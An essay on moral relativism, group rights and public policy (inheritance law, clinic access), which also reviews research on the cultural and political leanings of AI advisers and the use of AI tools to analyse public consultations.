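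Susan Moller Okin made the best-known case for looking inside the group in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). Her example was France, which in the 1980s quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife. Reporters eventually interviewed the wives, who described polygamy as barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in crowded French flats. Okin argued that defenders of group rights had overlooked the home, where cultures teach and enforce much of the inequality between the sexes. She wanted women, especially young women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights, because older women often have a stake in the existing rules.

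Some of Okin's critics thought she had made a similar mistake. Azizah al-Hibri, a Muslim legal scholar, objected that Okin conflated Islam with the patriarchal customs of some Muslim societies, and so overlooked the women who fight those customs on religious grounds. Bonnie Honig, a political theorist, argued that one practice can have several meanings. A veil may restrict one woman and help another to work in a city among strangers. These objections strengthen the case for consulting women, but they count against assuming that an outsider already knows what the women will say. If some of them support the half share, a ministry should not dismiss their answer as adaptive without evidence.

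People also belong to several groups at once, and the norms of those groups can conflict. The Minangkabau of West Sumatra are mostly Muslim. Their ancestral land traditionally passes from mothers to daughters, while Islamic rules usually give a son twice a daughter's share. Many families apply the older custom to ancestral land and the Islamic rules to property that the parents earned, a compromise they reached by arguing about it. An Indonesian official instructed to follow "the local norm" would not know which to apply. A relativist could reply that each person's own values settle the matter, but that would leave no group norm to defer to.

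### Values that only look universal

A ministry that rejects deference can make the opposite mistake and treat its own culture's assumptions as universal. The seemingly neutral idea of "equal shares" rests on the assumption that fairness means comparing what each child inherits, but people in the region may compare what each child can count on over a lifetime. It also treats land as something individuals own, and not every farming family sees land that way.

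Double standards are often a sign of this mistake. Earp's *Between Moral Relativism and Moral Hypocrisy* describes how people use female genital cutting as the standard counterexample to relativism, while critics accuse them of cultural bias because they judge practices closer to home more gently. A similar double standard can arise over inheritance. Until 1926, English law gave land to the eldest son when an owner left no will, and most British hereditary titles still pass only to men. A British adviser who calls unequal inheritance backward should be ready to say the same of those titles. Exposing a double standard shows that the adviser has applied a principle unevenly, but not whether to apply it everywhere or give it up.

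AI developers also have to draw a line between universal and local values. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether language models can judge the values in a text, using 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first sorted each issue as "consensus" or "pluralism". A good answer must hold firmly to "correct values" on a consensus issue, but include several perspectives and respect local law and feeling on a pluralism issue. The annotator's classification therefore determines whether a good answer about daughters' inheritance takes a firm position or presents several views. The sorting criteria include whether the disagreement has a recognised legal, scientific or ethical resolution, and they allow for consensus within a single region. But people often disagree about whether such a resolution exists.

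Good intentions can make these choices harder to see. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should help people flourish, but warns that such a system could contain hidden values, push users towards them and justify the push as benevolent. The paper also rejects the idea that AI should satisfy whatever preferences people have, and argues that users and communities should decide what a system aims at. That is reasonable for one adult choosing an assistant, but a community would still have to settle who speaks for it.

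### Between deference and a single standard

Several political philosophers have tried to accommodate cultural differences without accepting every cultural practice. Their proposals are easiest to compare by applying them to three possible inheritance laws. The ministry could make the half share compulsory, make equal shares the default but let owners write an unequal will, or make equal shares compulsory.

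John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), looked for principles of justice that people of different faiths and philosophies could each support for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. Each side would keep supporting the principles even if it became strong enough to impose its own, which distinguishes the consensus from a truce. He argued that on basic questions of justice, citizens owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept, so "our custom requires it" is not enough to justify a law. That rules out a compulsory half share, which makes a citizen's entitlement depend on her sex. Rawls's approach could permit either of the other laws, because he did not want the state to apply its principles of justice directly to the internal life of a family.

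The consensus includes only "reasonable" people, though, by which Rawls meant people who already accept that citizens are free and equal. Someone who thinks that men and women should have different legal standing is excluded. Rawls asked less of other countries. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) argues that liberal states should tolerate "decent" non-liberal societies if they respect a short list of human rights and consult their members. A foreign donor might therefore have to tolerate an inheritance law that Rawls would have rejected in a liberal state.

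Martha Nussbaum and Sen start from capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central ones, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, and holds that every government should bring every citizen up to a threshold of each. Societies may differ above the threshold and in how they realise each capability. Her list includes equal property rights, so the compulsory half share fails even if four hectares are plenty to live on. The default with free wills could pass if daughters left out of a will stay above the threshold in other ways. Critics ask who wrote the list. Nussbaum presents it as open to revision and as one that people of different traditions could endorse, but a government that adopts it still adopts a particular view of a good life.

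Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities, because he wanted each society to choose and weigh them through public argument. His approach forbids none of the three laws in advance, but it requires the ministry to compare how each would affect women's real freedom, and to hear from daughters and from critics outside the region. Sen stressed that owning property tends to give women more influence at home, which counts heavily against the half share. His approach avoids imposing an outsider's list, but it protects the daughter less than a fixed list would if the public argument goes badly.

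A rights floor is a set of protections that no cultural norm or majority may override. Norms may vary locally as long as they respect those protections. One argument for a floor is that moralities overlap. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts, and the philosophers Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have both argued for a universal minimal morality. Wong, a relativist, and Philippa Foot, who started from the opposite side, both concluded that human nature limits which moralities are acceptable. Another argument starts from respect for culture. If a norm has authority because members accept it, they must be able to hear alternatives, object and refuse without fear of violence. Anyone who wants to defer to a group's judgement therefore has a reason to protect the conditions its members need to form one.

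That second argument supports only a minimal floor of rights, such as physical safety, subsistence, free speech and the freedom to leave. This floor would permit even the compulsory half share, as long as no daughter ended up destitute, but adding equality before the law would rule the half share out. Appealing to "a rights floor" therefore does not settle the case until someone lists the rights, and each right added needs its own defence.

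Chandran Kukathas defends the most permissive position in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He thinks groups have no special rights as groups, but people are free to associate on terms that outsiders dislike. A community could keep the half share and shun a daughter who demanded more, but it could not stop her from leaving. In his view, the state should not force equal shares on the community. Kukathas accepts that some communities will treat their members badly, but he worries more about a state powerful enough to correct them all, because it would impose its mistakes on everyone.

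Okin replied in 2002 that women are often the least able to leave, because they tend to have less schooling and marry earlier, and that a person should not have to give up her family to be treated fairly. The half share makes leaving harder because it gives a daughter less to live on elsewhere. A Hutterite colony in Canada, which held all property in common, expelled members who had joined another church, and in 1970 the Supreme Court refused them any share of its assets. Kukathas answers that people are still free to leave even if they would lose a lot by doing so. Even if he is right, his principle gives the ministry little help, because the state cannot stay out of the matter when someone dies without a will and a court has to record the land in somebody's name.

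The equal default with free wills is compatible with most of these views. Rawls could accept it, Nussbaum could accept it on conditions, and a floor of either kind allows it. It would not fully satisfy Kukathas, but families that value the custom could keep it by writing wills. A ministry can therefore have good reason to choose this law without deciding which philosopher is right. But it should monitor the law's effects, because if relatives press every landowner into writing the same unequal will, daughters will be no better off than under the old rule.

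### Survey values in AI training data

Developers who train a model to reflect a country's values have to decide what to do with norms like the half share. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for such training from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice. Each request comes with a preferred reply that fits the respondent's values and a rejected reply that opposes them. The dataset has about 500,000 of these requests with their paired replies, and a model trained on them learns to give the preferred kind of reply.

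The researchers reproduced whatever values the survey recorded. If a respondent strongly believed that bribery can be justified, or that men should have more right to jobs than women, the dataset contains advice that defends that view. The researchers say they do not impose their own values, and they leave it to others in the field to decide how to handle controversial ones.

This faithfulness is useful for forecasting. A ministry that wants to predict resistance to equal inheritance needs to know how many people put men first, and a dataset without those answers would make resistance look too small. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model on one country's data at a time and compared its answers with that country's results in a separate study of cultural values. Training reduced the model's average error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India. But the trained models kept only about 18% of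 the variation between countries, so the original survey is a better source for forecasters on any question it covers, though neither source shows what people will do.

The same data cannot justify advice, because they record what people believe and not whether they are right. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the survey questions about how people ought to behave, since these bear most directly on what an AI should recommend. But the prompt that generated the data turned respondents' beliefs into recommendations, because it instructed the model to "take sides" and argue strongly for the respondent's position. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply firmly advises against it on the basis of a survey respondent's view of strikes.

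The human evaluation has the same limit, because it asked people which reply was more typical of their country. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's reply over the original model's about two thirds of the time. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A model aligned with the national average would give this person worse advice. It might also tell a daughter to accept her half share because most people around her would.

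The study may also show the opposite danger. Training barely changed the models' answers about equality between the sexes, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety norms already built into the models may be why. If so, the developers have set a minimum standard of their own. It may well be a good one, but nobody in India or Zimbabwe voted for it, and an official who uses the model cannot easily tell what it is.

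### Questions to answer before a norm counts

Before an office adds a norm to its decision criteria, an analyst should answer these questions in writing:

- Does the forecast already include everything about the norm that matters, such as evasion, family conflict or distress?
- Does the norm guide the conduct of the people who hold it, or does it mainly restrict others?
- What do the people who bear its cost think of it when they can answer in private?
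- What other groups do they belong to, and do the norms of those groups agree?
- What would a person lose by refusing to follow it, or by leaving?
- Does it breach a protection that nobody may override, and would the office enforce that protection against its own customs?
- What further premise turns the norm into a reason, and who will defend that premise in public?

The Congolese burial custom does fairly well on these questions. Families want to bury their own dead, and the relatives who suffer when officials forbid it mostly hold the norm themselves. But the rites can also infect neighbours who never agreed to the risk, so the office has grounds to give the custom some weight without letting it rule out safe burial. The norm behind the clinic's rule requiring a husband's consent does much worse. It restricts women because of other people's beliefs, and a woman who refuses to ask may have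 nowhere else to go. The office should use that norm to predict who will stay away from the clinic, but leave it out of the criteria.

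## Managing the values an AI adviser brings

Even if an office keeps a norm such as the husband's-consent rule out of its criteria, the advice it gets from an LLM can still reflect values the office didn't choose. The LLM's answer about the three clinic designs depends partly on the text its developer trained it on, the people who rated its earlier answers, and the rules the developer wrote for it.

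### How a model acquires its leanings

A language model is first trained to predict text, and it absorbs the framings common in that text. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) examined a 2021 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had barely adjusted after this stage. More than 93% of its training data was in English, much of it American. The researchers asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. It presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as an argument for controlling immigration. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because negotiators had already worded the documents to suit many countries. These few examples from an old model illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

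Developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, so the choice of raters matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained copies of several small models on different groups' ratings. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. However, the scores came from another LLM, which may have its own biases.

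Raters' cultures also affect what a model learns to treat as harmful. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight sets of safety ratings. In six of them, a rater's cultural region helped predict the ratings even after accounting for characteristics such as age and gender. They estimate that if developers ignored culture, roughly 10% of items would pass as safe even though raters from some cultural backgrounds consider them unsafe.

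Some developers also train models to follow written principles. Ali and colleagues object that one such method, Constitutional AI, bypasses disagreement by fixing the principles in advance. The criticism is fair, but people can at least read and dispute a published principle, which is much harder to do with a leaning that comes from billions of web pages. Governments can also influence the principles models follow. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and developers have since tuned their models using their own neutrality tests.

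### How leanings show in a briefing

Suppose the model has the correct reach figures for all three clinics. Its briefing might list privacy and travel costs but leave out quarrels at home. It might describe home visits as "removing a barrier" or as "going around the family". It might also put Y first, and a busy official may not read much further.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), a study in which GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany, found a shared pattern in the models' priorities. The study attributes the pattern to public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and healthcare. An official who checks only for left-wing or right-wing bias could miss the pattern because it does not fit that scale.

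A model may also assume the wrong country's rules. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give only one answer, the models described American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, most answers stayed general or compared several countries. An official who asks for a single recommendation may therefore get a more confident answer that rests on an unstated assumption about the country.

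### What political neutrality tests have found

The largest recent test asked people on both sides of an issue what they thought of the same answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, recruited 7,434 Americans and covered 20 disputed issues, with prompts based on real Reddit posts. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval that an answer *y* gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers define the neutral answer as:

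*y*\* = the *y* in *P* with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

An answer belongs to *P* if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. Without this condition, an answer that both sides dislike equally would count as neutral. Grok's ordinary answers came close to that. Both sides scored them at about 0.6, and other answers usually did better with at least one side and no worse with the other.

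Liberals rated the other four models' ordinary answers higher than conservatives did. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, scoring 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and 0.64. The lean varied by issue, and most models did better with conservatives on school vouchers. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 write one short paragraph for each side, it scored 0.69 and 0.68, and this format produced the most neutral answer on 12 of the 20 issues. People scored these answers only slightly lower than answers that argued their own side, although conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion.

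Balanced approval is a sensible target for a public information service, but it can mislead an office. It measures whether people like an answer, not whether the answer is complete. The result also depends on which groups are compared. If the clinic office compares approval among husbands and village elders, a briefing could satisfy both groups and still leave out what unmarried women need.

What counts as neutral also depends on the request. *NewsBench* (2026) therefore sorts prompts into types, such as factual, loaded and open-ended, and judges the responses to each type by a different standard. An official who asks for the strongest case for a policy should get a one-sided answer, but one who asks for a comparison should not.

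Good source material seems to help AI models convey political positions fairly. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how fairly GPT, Claude and Qwen conveyed the positions of German and Dutch parties. With adequate sources, the scores for German parties were all between 94% and 99%. When the sources lacked the relevant information, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke fell 28 points below its scores for the other parties.

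### Do questionnaires measure anything stable?

Many studies give models a political or cultural questionnaire and report where the answers fall on a map or a left–right scale. A Swiss study gives good reason to doubt that these results predict the advice models give on real policies. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that members of the Swiss parliament had also answered. As in earlier studies, the models generally agreed more with parties further to the left. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referenda and asked for a yes or no. The eight models that usually answered had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but on the referenda they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

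Left-wing parties mostly campaign for change, so a model that rejects more proposals when given the details will look more centrist. Grok, the extreme case, answered yes to only three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. A model like this could favour whichever clinic design the brief describes as current. Part of the shift may come from the answer format, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referenda only two. Eight models are also a small sample.

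Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the instability directly. They asked 12 models, most of them small, the ten survey questions behind the standard map of cultural values. They used 30 wordings of the instructions, and also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (*σ*(repeats) + *σ*(wordings)) / *σ*(models)

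Each *σ* is a standard deviation. The numerator adds the spread across repeats to the spread across wordings, and the denominator is the spread between models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 42% of the measurable combinations, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model on the map by as much as the distance between real countries.

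This is a strong objection to ranking models by their values, but a weaker one to the claim that they share a leaning. Suppose three models rate the acceptability of divorce at 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10, and each answer varies by about 0.3. That variation is three times the gap between one model and the next, so nobody can say which model is the most liberal, but all three are clearly on the liberal side. Nguyen and Ahmad's own results fit this reading, because all ten models that answered enough questions fell in the half of the map associated with Western self-expression.

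In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also questioned whether a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Questionnaires in general are part of the problem. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and found that their answers to abstract value surveys only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete situations. An office will therefore learn more by testing a model repeatedly on its own briefs than by looking up the model's position on a map of cultural values.

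### Three kinds of pluralism for three jobs

Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model could be pluralistic in three ways. In Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views acceptable in public debate. In steerable pluralism, the model follows a stated set of values. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

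An options paper needs the range, because a minister should see what can be said for each option before choosing. Later work has shown that longer lists are not necessarily better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures, where *H* is the set of views that people actually hold or think defensible, and *M* is the set that the model lists:

Coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

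Validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|

If people hold five views about the clinic, and the model lists eight, four of which match, coverage is 80% but validity is only 50%. The minister would read four views that nobody holds and miss one of the five real ones. Both figures depend on who compiled the list of views people hold, so an office that leaves compiling that list to the model has nothing to check the model's eight views against.

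A stated set of values works well when the model is helping to carry out a decision. If voters elected a government that promised women could get care without anyone's permission, staff guidance and leaflets should follow that promise. Models seem to handle explicit priorities better than hints about culture. In the emergency triage study, capable models followed priorities consistently when the prompt stated them in plain language. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek adapted their social budgets only weakly when the country changed from Spain to Germany. The office should write the priorities down, in order, and have the minister approve them. An instruction to "support families" leaves the model to decide whether a wife's privacy or her husband's wishes come first. Even with an electoral mandate, a government has no authority to instruct a model to ignore a rights floor.

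The office should use the population's spread of answers only for forecasting, when it needs to know how many husbands will object. But synthetic respondents are often inaccurate, even for forecasting, and Yao and colleagues found that they reflected some subgroups more than others. Saakyan and colleagues found that models did not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures, but that models with extra training could identify items on which those raters would disagree. An office could use a similar method to decide which questions most need a survey of real people.

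Using one kind of model for a job that suits another causes predictable mistakes. If a model that matches residents' opinions writes the options paper, it will tend to recommend Z, the most popular design. This makes approval a criterion again, although nobody has argued that it should be one. The paper may also give a view held by 5% of residents only 5% of the space, even if those residents are the women who would have to ask permission. A model that follows the government's values would instead leave out the objections that the minister most needs to hear before deciding.

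In staff guidance, presenting the full range of views reopens a question that elected officials have settled. A nurse who reads that "some believe a husband should be consulted" may reasonably conclude that she can insist on consulting him. In a forecast, presenting the full range makes a view held by 2% of husbands look as important as one held by 60%, while relying on the government's values may produce a prediction that people will behave as the government hopes. One policy can need all three kinds of document at different stages, so the office should request them separately and label each with its purpose.

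### Categories that someone chose earlier

All three kinds can leave the original list of options unchanged. A model could present every view about X, Y and Z and still leave out what a woman wants if she wants a midwife in her own village. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this problem "ontological flattening". It occurs when a system turns a disputed idea into a fixed category and the people affected cannot challenge it.

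One of Mushkani's examples comes from a project on AI-generated images of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between images. Many of their answers were neutral, but the training method needed a preferred image in each pair. The training data therefore no longer recorded whether a neutral answer meant that the two images were equally good, that an image showed too little to judge, or that the question made no sense.

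Mushkani accepts that software has to simplify, and considers this legitimate when the office documents its reasons, records dissent and lets affected people revise the categories. The evidence is limited, because the cases are Mushkani's own related projects and nobody has yet validated the proposed audit framework. But the clinic's "reach" figure also oversimplifies, since it does not show which women had to ask permission.

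An experiment shows how much the analysis of policy documents depends on who sets the categories. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used four methods to identify themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. Five human experts read the documents closely and noticed assumptions and connections that the AI models missed. A statistical model, which groups words that tend to appear together, produced 14 rough topics at very little cost but gave no quotations to support them.

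The other two ways used an LLM. In one, analysts worked with a customised version of GPT-4 in a chat window. The model attached 713 labels, each with a quotation, to passages, and the analysts built 12 themes from them. In the other, a script sent each document to the model, which returned 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes. Reducing the themes to nine took two more rounds, using criteria that the researchers wrote. Such criteria determine which themes exist, so the automated method still depended on human judgement.

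Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods. They differ in speed, cost, depth and human control, and an office has to decide how much each of these matters. Both LLM methods also sent documents to an outside company, which some offices' rules forbid. The researchers recommend the chat method as a default for analysts, with a written protocol and a senior official who signs off on the choice. This seems sensible, though the experiment used an older model and only English documents. United Nations texts may also be an unusually easy test, since GPT-3 distorted their values least. An office should test its chosen method on a few of its own documents, including some that argue strongly for one side, before relying on it.

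### The brief-swapping test

An office can test its AI adviser by giving it the same brief several times, changing one thing each time. Developers test for political bias in a similar way. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes 556 sets of prompts that keep the topic and template fixed and vary only the political side or demographic group. For the clinic, the brief should contain the three designs, the predicted reach of each, the relevant law and the criteria. The table shows what to change and what a reliable adviser would do.

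| Change | Keep fixed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Facts, law and criteria | Same ranking and considerations |
| Language | Facts, law and criteria | Same ranking and considerations |
| Name of the country | Facts, law and criteria | Same ranking, unless the model cites a relevant fact that officials can confirm |
| Stated values | Facts and law | A different ranking wherever the new values require one |

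The test in the last row checks whether the model responds to instructions, because an adviser that always recommends Y would pass the other three. If the office replaces "maximise the number of women treated" with "maximise residents' approval" and supplies the approval figures, Z should move to the top. This change is only a test of the model and doesn't make approval a good criterion.

The office should run each version about twenty times, varying the wording slightly and reordering the options each time. Suppose Y comes first in 18 of 20 answers in English and 11 of 20 in the local language. If language made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time. A result of 18 against 15 could easily be chance. The office should also run the brief once asking for a single recommendation and once asking for a comparison, since Wang and Suresh found that models'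 assumptions were clearer when the prompt demanded one answer.

To compare what the answers omit, officials should write a checklist of considerations before they read any answers. For the clinic it might include privacy, travel, cost, family conflict, the risk of closure and women's freedom to decide. Two people then mark which items each answer mentions, without knowing which version of the brief produced it. If family conflict appears in 17 answers in one language and 4 in the other, officials reading in different languages are getting different advice, even if the ranking never changes. Wang and Suresh used human readers for a similar task because an LLM might share the bias it was supposed to detect. Some of the women who would use the clinic should help write the checklist, since comparing answers cannot reveal a consideration that they all omit.

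A bilingual official should check the translation first, because a clumsy phrase can change an answer as much as the language does. The effect of language varies greatly between models. In the Swiss referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the votes, and Mistral Large on only 50%. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study of 33 languages in which the prompt's language mattered more than an assigned nationality, and another of five Western European languages that found very few differences. An office also should not assume that the answer in the local language reflects local values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements changed with the language, but the changes only partly matched the values of its speakers.

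If the ranking changes when it shouldn't, the office can add the missing law or evidence to the brief, state the criteria more precisely and run the test again. If the ranking still changes when it shouldn't, people should do the ranking, but the office can still use the model to draft text. Checking the ranking with another company's model offers less protection than it seems to, because the two models may agree as a result of a shared leaning. On Barmettler's questionnaire, leading models from different developers agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians from the same party did.

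The office should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because newer versions are not always more consistent. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored successive models on contrasting pairs of political prompts, and the average score fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 57.2% for GPT-5.5.

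## Gathering public views with AI

Even a consistent AI adviser can't weigh a consideration that nobody has told it about. Governments usually look for missing considerations by consulting the public, and some now use AI to sort the responses. People send in their views, and analysts draw up a list of themes, match each response to the themes it mentions, and write a summary for ministers. A minority view can disappear at any of these steps.

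Suppose the health office asks for comments on its three clinic designs and receives 5,000 responses. Fifty come from women who like the idea of home visits but worry that neighbours who see a nurse at the door will know someone inside is ill. Consultations are meant to find concerns like this. The office could easily address it by sending nurses without uniforms, but only if decision-makers hear about it.

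### Who responds

People choose whether to respond to a consultation, and campaign groups encourage many of them to do so. The Independent Water Commission (2025) asked for evidence on how the government should regulate water in England and Wales. About 96% of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage, and only 1,605 came through the commission's 73-question online form.

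Campaigns bring in people who would never work through 73 questions. But the number of responses then depends partly on how many people the organisers can reach, so the share of responses expressing a view doesn't measure the share of the public who hold it. In the clinic consultation, some of the women who need permission to travel may also need permission to respond. Software cannot recover views they never submitted, so the office would have to go and interview them.

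LLMs make the counts even less reliable, because one person can now produce a thousand differently worded letters. Officials can easily spot a template, like the one behind the 970 WildFish campaign responses, but varied AI-written letters look like independent opinions. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an AI tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. If the clinic consultation received 2,000 generated letters, the fifty women would fall from 1% of responses to 0.7%, and their point would be easier to overlook.

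Schmitz suggests letting each citizen make only one submission. This would stop most flooding, but the office would have to check identities, which could frighten off a woman who disagrees with her husband. A trusted local organisation could perhaps do the checking and pass on the responses without names. The office should not discard text just because it looks AI-written, since people who write poorly or in a second language have good reasons to use an LLM.

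### Finding the themes

The British government's Consult tool proposes a list of themes for each consultation question, which the policy team can edit. An LLM then matches every response to the themes. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

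The Commission handled some responses differently from the rest. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. The Commission also excluded more than 4,000 campaign responses from the main analysis because they did not follow its questions. An organisation with the staff to write a long submission could therefore count on a human reader, while most members of the public could not.

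The UK Department for Transport developed its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute. An LLM processes the consultation responses several times, in a different random order each time, and suggests themes on each pass. A further step merges duplicate themes. The tool also looks for what the Department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes.

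The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on 11 questions that people had already analysed. CAT found 75% of their themes overall, ranging from 57% to 85% by question. Half of the themes it proposed matched none of theirs, and the test could not show whether each was an invention or a real point that the human analysts had missed or thought minor. In live consultations, CAT's first list contained 90% of the themes that officials finally approved, but this was an easier test because the officials had seen the list before they decided.

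The human review is therefore important, but it may be too small to catch a rare view. In the Department's worked example, officials who read 120 of 5,000 responses can be about 95% confident of seeing every main theme at least once, assuming each theme appears in at least 5% of responses. The fifty women make up only 1%, and a random sample of 120 would miss all of them about 30% of the time. Reading 300 responses would cut that chance to below 5%. At the average speed reviewers reported, this would take about five more hours, which is little extra work for a consultation that may cost £80,000 or more.

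Even if the tool detects the women's point, the tool may merge it into a broader theme such as "concerns about home visits". The women would then be counted with men who object to home visits on principle, and a minister could read the total as support for the consent rule.

Still, AI has an advantage for minorities because both tools process every response, whereas people working without AI sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation.

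A check used with Consult could help to find missing themes. When the government consulted on reforming disability benefits, reviewers could mark a response "none of the above" if it made a real point that no theme covered, and they did so for 4.5% of the responses they checked. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, takes this as reassurance in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that the list missed no common theme. That is fair, but 4.5% of 70,738 responses is about 3,200, and rare views are most likely to be among them. Somebody should read those responses before the office closes the list of themes.

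### Matching responses to themes

CAT has several LLMs vote on each response, and assigns a theme only if a majority agree. The Department found that voting improved accuracy overall, but it may not help with unusual views. Suppose three LLMs vote independently. If each recognises a familiar theme 80% of the time, a majority will recognise it 90% of the time. But if each recognises an unfamiliar theme only 40% of the time, a majority will recognise it just 35% of the time. Real votes are not independent, and CAT's models may well share blind spots because they all belong to Google's Gemini family.

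Both teams measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that a person also chose) and recall (the share of the person's themes that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response, and the tool assigns only A and B, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each response and take the average.

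CAT scored 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when they started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different responses, but the gap suggests that people tend to leave plausible labels unchanged. Consult's evaluation used only the second method, and the median reviewer spent 19 seconds on a response. Agreement between Consult and a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers, but these figures came from different rounds and experts had revised the themes in between, so the comparison may favour Consult.

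For the water review, the UK government reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. Consult's advantage is much smaller in the F1 scores, which were 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against each group and 0.74 between the groups. In the Department's tests, which were mostly blind, agreement corrected for chance was 0.56 between CAT and people and 0.52 among people. Overall, both tools seem to match responses to themes about as well as people do.

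But a high average F1 is weak evidence that a tool finds rare themes. Suppose each of the fifty women's responses contains two themes, and the tool always misses the one about neighbours. F1 for those responses falls from 1 to 0.67, but the average over all 5,000 falls by only 0.003. The Incubator for AI also checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, and found that themes moved by half a place on average. It excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so the check could not have detected this problem.

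### Accuracy for different groups of people

The Department tested whether CAT was less accurate for some demographic groups. It used 3,612 answers to three questions, written by about 1,200 people recruited online. The table gives the difference in F1 between each group and a comparison group, after adjusting for the other characteristics. F1 for someone in all the comparison groups was about 0.70.

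| Group | Compared with | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | White | +0.03 |
| Mixed or multiple ethnic groups | White | +0.03 |
| Black or Black British | White | +0.02 |
| English not main language | English main language | −0.01 |
| Disabled | Not disabled | +0.01 |
| Men | Women | −0.01 |
| Aged 60 and over | Under 30 | +0.02 |
| Postgraduate qualification | A-levels | −0.01 |

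Only the first two differences are statistically significant, and both favour minority groups. (Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, which dates the evaluation to December 2025, wrongly reports that CAT was less accurate for certain groups.) Consult's scores on the disability benefits consultation were also nearly equal for disabled respondents (0.819) and others (0.815).

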